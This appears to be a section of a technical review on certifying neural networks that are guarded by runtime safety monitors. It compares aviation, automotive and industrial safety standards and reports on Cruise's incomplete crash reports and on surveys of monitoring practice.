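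Even the reports that companies must file may be incomplete. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise's reports left out the dragging, and NHTSA discovered the omission from video it had requested from the company. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and amended its reports on four other crashes. It also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for providing a false record, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

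NHTSA's settlement required Cruise to report its vehicles' mileage, the number in operation, their traffic violations and major software updates. The announcement does not mention interventions by the cars' own monitors. Mileage and crash reports can show whether a whole vehicle is safe, but not whether its supervisory layer is responsible. Determining that would require a log of every intervention, with enough sensor data to estimate what the car would have done otherwise. Terrosi and colleagues could determine this exactly in their simulator.

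## What standards bodies accept and what practitioners report

A certifier reviewing a neural network guarded by a monitor has to decide whether the manufacturer may develop the network less rigorously than its task would otherwise require, and what the monitor must do to justify this. Engineers call such a reduction *certification credit*. Standards for aircraft, cars and industrial plant all grant it for conventional software on similar terms. The monitor must meet the strict requirements, catch the failures that matter, and not fail together with the component it guards. The standards differ in how much of this credit a neural network can use.

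Rigour here means how thoroughly developers plan, review, test and document their work, not how often the product fails. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains that safety assessments normally give software no failure rate, because only hardware fails at random. But under its machine learning guidance, when an assessment needs numbers, the network's measured performance should provide a cautious estimate of how likely each type of failure is.

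### How aircraft makers earn credit

Aviation's assurance levels depend on the worst effect of a failure: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for none. If a monitor protects against a function's errors, DO-178B, the 1992 guidance on airborne software, allows developers to lower the function to the level that corresponds to losing it.

If a wrong altitude reading could cause a crash, it is classed as catastrophic, while a blank display that would only add greatly to the pilots' workload is classed as major. A monitor that blanks every wrong reading therefore lets the altitude software drop from level A to level C. The monitor must meet level A and detect the faults it is designed for under all necessary conditions. It must also be independent, so that the failure that causes the hazard cannot also disable the monitor. If a blank display could also cause a crash,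 the monitor would not lower the software's level.

DO-178C replaced DO-178B in 2011 and kept monitoring as an architectural option. ARP4754, the guidance on developing aircraft systems, now covers the choice of levels. Fenn and colleagues list the five patterns in its first version, from 1996. One separates functions by partitions, two use dissimilar designs, and the other two are the active-monitor and backup patterns described earlier. The 2010 revision states a more general rule. If a catastrophe can happen only when two independent parts both go wrong, developers may give one part level A and the other no lower than C, or give both level B. A manufacturer can use this rule to lower a level only once. If it has already lowered a landing system from A to C because the aircraft has a second, independent one, it can't use a monitor inside the first system to lower the network's level further.

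DO-178C also requires evidence that the software does nothing unintended, which is hard to provide for neural networks. Testers normally derive tests from the requirements and record which code those tests exercise. Code that no test reaches may contain a function that nobody asked for. Cofer points out that this method doesn't work for a learned component, because nothing in its source code traces back to a requirement. He proposes using runtime assurance to contain any unintended behaviour instead.

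The standards organisation ASTM International wrote F3269 for this purpose. The 2017 edition covers unmanned aircraft with "complex functions", which include neural networks, and the 2021 revision extends it to aircraft systems generally. According to Cofer, the aim was a standard that would let the US Federal Aviation Administration accept the monitors and architecture once, so that the manufacturer could keep improving the complex function without recertifying the aircraft. This would be very valuable for networks that developers retrain often. However, this approach assumes that a monitor protects as well after retraining as before. The simulation by Terrosi and colleagues showed that this can be false when the monitor's protection rests on measured coverage instead of a proof.

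### A ceiling at level C

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) says that, whatever the architecture, the agency will initially accept only applications in which the machine-learning part contains no items at level A or B. Developers may not reduce the level of individual items inside that part, although separate machine-learning parts may have different levels. EASA gives its limited experience as the reason and intends to revisit the limit.

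SAE International and the European organisation EUROCAE are jointly writing an industry standard with the same upper limit for aircraft. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only supervised learning completed before deployment, up to level C. For air traffic control systems on the ground, the draft goes one level higher than EASA's paper, which excludes the ground levels that its own comparison table places alongside C.

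In a catastrophic application, the A-and-C split therefore requires a monitored network to be at level C. The credit does not permit a lower level, and neither EASA nor the draft standard would allow a higher one. A network without a monitor cannot be approved for such a function under this guidance.

EASA allows a "safety net", its term for an output monitor with a traditional backup, to compensate for incomplete evidence about how the network learned or why it gives its answers, but not for gaps in the safety assessment. EASA adds that the safety net may have to meet independence requirements of its own.

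None of these documents is a settled rule yet. EASA published its first formal proposal, on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments had closed by September 2026, but EASA had not yet published its responses or a second proposal for individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present (EASA, 2026).

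The industry standard is late as well. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming at the time to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The supporting volume of worked use cases is targeted for mid-2027, so the first applicants may have to interpret the standard without it. For the older framework, SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) offers advice on parts of the current ARP4754 that may be unclear in practice.

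### The runway detector, part by part

EASA's paper describes a landing aid that the agency studied with the company Daedalean. A camera on the aircraft's nose films the ground ahead, neural networks find the runway and its outline, and other software works out how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. In the version EASA analyses, the system only advises the pilot, and its errors can contribute to failures rated as severe as "hazardous". If the system were linked to an autopilot, the analysis would have to cover more severe failures.

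Applying the ARP4754 rules to both versions gives the levels below. When the monitor detects an error, it disables the guidance, and the fallback is to abandon the landing and climb away.

| Part | Pilot flies (hazardous) | Autopilot flies (catastrophic) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor, and the logic that disables the guidance | B | A |
| Image processing that the monitor relies on | B | A |
| Software that flies the climb | None, the pilot does it | A |
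| Networks, and software that only they use | C or D | C |

The last row assumes that losing the guidance is at worst a major failure, which is reasonable on a clear day with fuel to spare. But if an aircraft in fog had no other way to land, losing the guidance could itself be catastrophic. The networks would then need level A, which neither EASA nor the draft standard would accept.

The layout of the computers affects the cost. In EASA's example, the networks run on their own processor, and a main unit does nearly everything else, from preparing the images to most of the monitoring. The manufacturer would have to develop everything on that unit to the level required for the monitor, or prove that the less critical software can't interfere with the monitor.

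The hardest part is deciding what the monitor should check. One conventional method is to compare the networks' position with satellite positioning. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 15 metres of the centreline, the satellite position is wrong by at most $s$, and the monitor raises an alarm when the two positions differ by more than $T$. The largest network error that can pass unnoticed is $T + s$, so the monitor needs

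$$T + s \le 15 \text{ m}.$$

A threshold of 10 metres works if $s$ is 5 metres, but no threshold works if $s$ is 20 metres. Whenever a threshold does work, the satellite position is accurate to within 15 metres and could guide the aircraft by itself. The networks may make the approach more precise, but safety no longer depends on them. If somebody jams the satellite signal, which is when a camera-based system would be most useful, the monitor has no satellite position to compare against and must disable the guidance.

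A monitor that assesses the camera images avoids this dependence, but it is required to detect every relevant failure under all operating conditions. The three-check chain in Dario and colleagues' runway experiment fell far short of this requirement. It caught about half of the network's errors and greatly reduced availability.

### Cars

ISO 26262 sorts safety requirements for cars into four integrity levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Below them is QM, or ordinary quality management. The standard lets developers split a requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, which is called *decomposition*. An ASIL D requirement can be split into C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM. When one element performs the function and the other protects it, the protecting element should be assigned the higher level.

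This looks more generous than aviation. With the D-plus-QM split, a driving network would need no safety-specific development. But each element must satisfy the original requirement by itself, and many monitors for driving networks do not. The lidar check of Bansal and colleagues could plausibly satisfy a requirement not to hit a sufficiently large stationary obstacle in clear air at speeds below about 60 km/h, but not a requirement not to hit a pedestrian who is about to step into the road. Only the network might satisfy the pedestrian requirement, so that requirement cannot be split between the network and the monitor.

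ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a network that overlooks a pedestrian may be working as its developers built it. Investigators found no broken component behind the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to AI components in road vehicles. It treats the architecture around a network as one source of evidence, alongside the training data and test results, in an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. There is no fixed rule for how much a monitor of a given quality reduces that risk.

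UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, moves even further from a system of levels. It requires a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe, but doesn't prescribe an architecture or a pass mark. A developer may rely on a monitor but has to defend each claim about it, including that it is independent. The standard also requires measurements in service that would show when a claim has stopped being true. If a safety case relies on a coverage of 0.95, for instance, the developer needs a way to notice that retraining has lowered it to 0.6. This addresses changing coverage more directly than a development level does, but the result depends heavily on how critically the assessor examines the safety case.

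### Industrial plant

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, separates the system that controls a machine from an independent safety function that shuts the machine down when necessary. This separation suits neural networks well. Only the safety function needs a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. However, unless developers build the controller as a safety system too, they must assume that it fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours.

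Suppose a plant may have at most one accident in 100 million hours. If its network controller creates a hazard once in 100,000 hours, or about once in eleven years, the safety function may fail on at most one demand in 1,000. If the network creates a hazard every 1,000 hours, the safety function has to act about nine times a year. The standard classifies anything above one demand a year as frequent. The limit then applies to the safety function's dangerous failures per hour, and the safety function alone must meet the target of one in 100 million hours. The network needs no safety level in either case, but a poor network makes the safety function much harder to build.

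The standard is much more restrictive about AI inside the safety function. Its tables of software techniques list using AI to correct faults as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024, usually cited as TR 5469) was written to provide the missing guidance. It treats AI inside a safety function separately from conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment.

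TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to set some, and its first part is titled "Requirements". ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the second part, on guidance, again includes conventional safety functions around AI. The third part will contain examples. The comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026, so manufacturers do not yet have finished examples to follow.

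### Whether a simple monitor exists

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue for certifying the safety layer instead of the neural network. They argue that trying to make AI itself safe forces developers to restrict it, which wastes the ability they wanted it for, and that its safety is still hard to prove. They base their approach on nuclear plants, where an independent trip system shuts down the reactor whatever the controller does. If a developer adds AI to a plant that already has such a system, the safety argument needs only one addition, proof that the AI and its monitor cannot interfere with the trip system. The AI's mistakes then stop production more often, but this is a reliability problem and needs much less rigorous evidence.

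Winther and Fredriksen would keep the old control logic as a fallback where no independent trip exists. The developer then has to justify essentially the same assumptions as the Simplex proof, and show that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old logic fail. Winther and Fredriksen would also let the AI keep learning in service, because their argument treats it as a black box. The draft aviation standard excludes learning in service, and that caution seems right for any monitor without a proof.

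Others argue that such a monitor often doesn't exist for perception. Fenn and colleagues accept that the evidence for runtime assurance in aviation is compelling, but they note that many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are themselves machine-learned, and that ordinary-looking inputs that make the network fail are even harder to specify. Cofer also doubts whether engineers can always find a simpler monitor. EASA considers it relatively simple to monitor the limits of an operating domain described by a few numbers, but much more complicated to do so for camera images, for which it suggests an out-of-distribution detector.

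That suggestion conflicts with EASA's own limit on machine-learning components. A learned monitor is one, so it can't have level A or B, but in the runway example the monitor is the part that needs A or B. For hazardous functions there may be a way around this, because ARP4754 also allows two independent parts at level C, and a network and a learned monitor could be those two parts. The applicant would have to show that they are independent, which is difficult if they learned from the same images. This guidance doesn't provide that option for catastrophic functions.

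Winther and Fredriksen's example shows where the two sides disagree. They propose to keep cars in lane without AI by laying a cable under the road for a simple sensor to follow, and to prevent collisions with lidar or radar and simple rules. The cable would work, but every road would need one. The lidar rule works for large stationary objects but has the problem with snow that Jackson and colleagues described.

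Both sides seem right, but about different hazards. Runtime assurance is the most credible route to certification available when engineers can define a hazard in physical terms and measure it without interpreting a scene, as with terrain, reactor temperature or the edge of a permitted flying area. If recognising the hazard is itself the task that needs a network, the difficulty moves from the network to the monitor. A precise specification can reduce this difficulty. Fenn and colleagues note that engineers may be able to formally verify a learned switching decision if they can specify it exactly.

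### What practitioners report

There is much less evidence on how companies specify and run their monitors than there is guidance. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 publications, 100 academic and 36 from "grey" literature such as company blogs and white papers. It found clear differences between the two groups in the goals of monitoring and in what they monitored. The literature focuses mainly on model performance and *drift*, a gradual change in the data. It often overlooks practitioners' problems, and there are few automated tools that a team can adapt to its own system.

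The review covers machine learning of every kind, including online shops and fraud detection. Most monitoring in these applications alerts engineers that a deployed model is getting worse, so that they can repair or retrain it. Such an alert can still be useful to a retailer after a day, but a monitor in a control loop has a different job, and a day would be far too late for a car approaching a lorry. In both kinds of monitoring, the correct answers are rarely available during operation, so engineers watch for changes in the inputs or predictions instead. This is a weakness because, as the tests on recorded data showed, unusual inputs are not the same as wrong answers.

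Some problems are mundane. Naveed and colleagues list missing values, wrong data formats and failures in the software that collects and prepares the data. Fenn and colleagues add that networks often run on faster, specialised hardware, so the monitor may compare a network's output with an input from a different moment.

EASA also makes the applicant responsible for monitoring from the start, whereas in ordinary machine learning it belongs to the operations phase, after the developers have released the model. Before the system enters service, the applicant must decide which data to record and set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. Afterwards, it must use the recorded data to check whether the safety margins are shrinking. A company that adds the monitor as an operations tool only once the network works would find it hard to produce this evidence.

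Earlier reviews offer limited help with these decisions. Naveed and colleagues describe one that combined a literature review with interviews and produced five steps for handling problems in service: define, measure, assess, act and control. Another, on AI in healthcare, found little evidence or practical guidance on how to monitor performance. Such studies depend on what people choose to publish or tell an interviewer, and a company has little reason to describe a monitor that failed. They can show which problems practitioners recognise, but not how often a monitor in a certified product misses a hazard.
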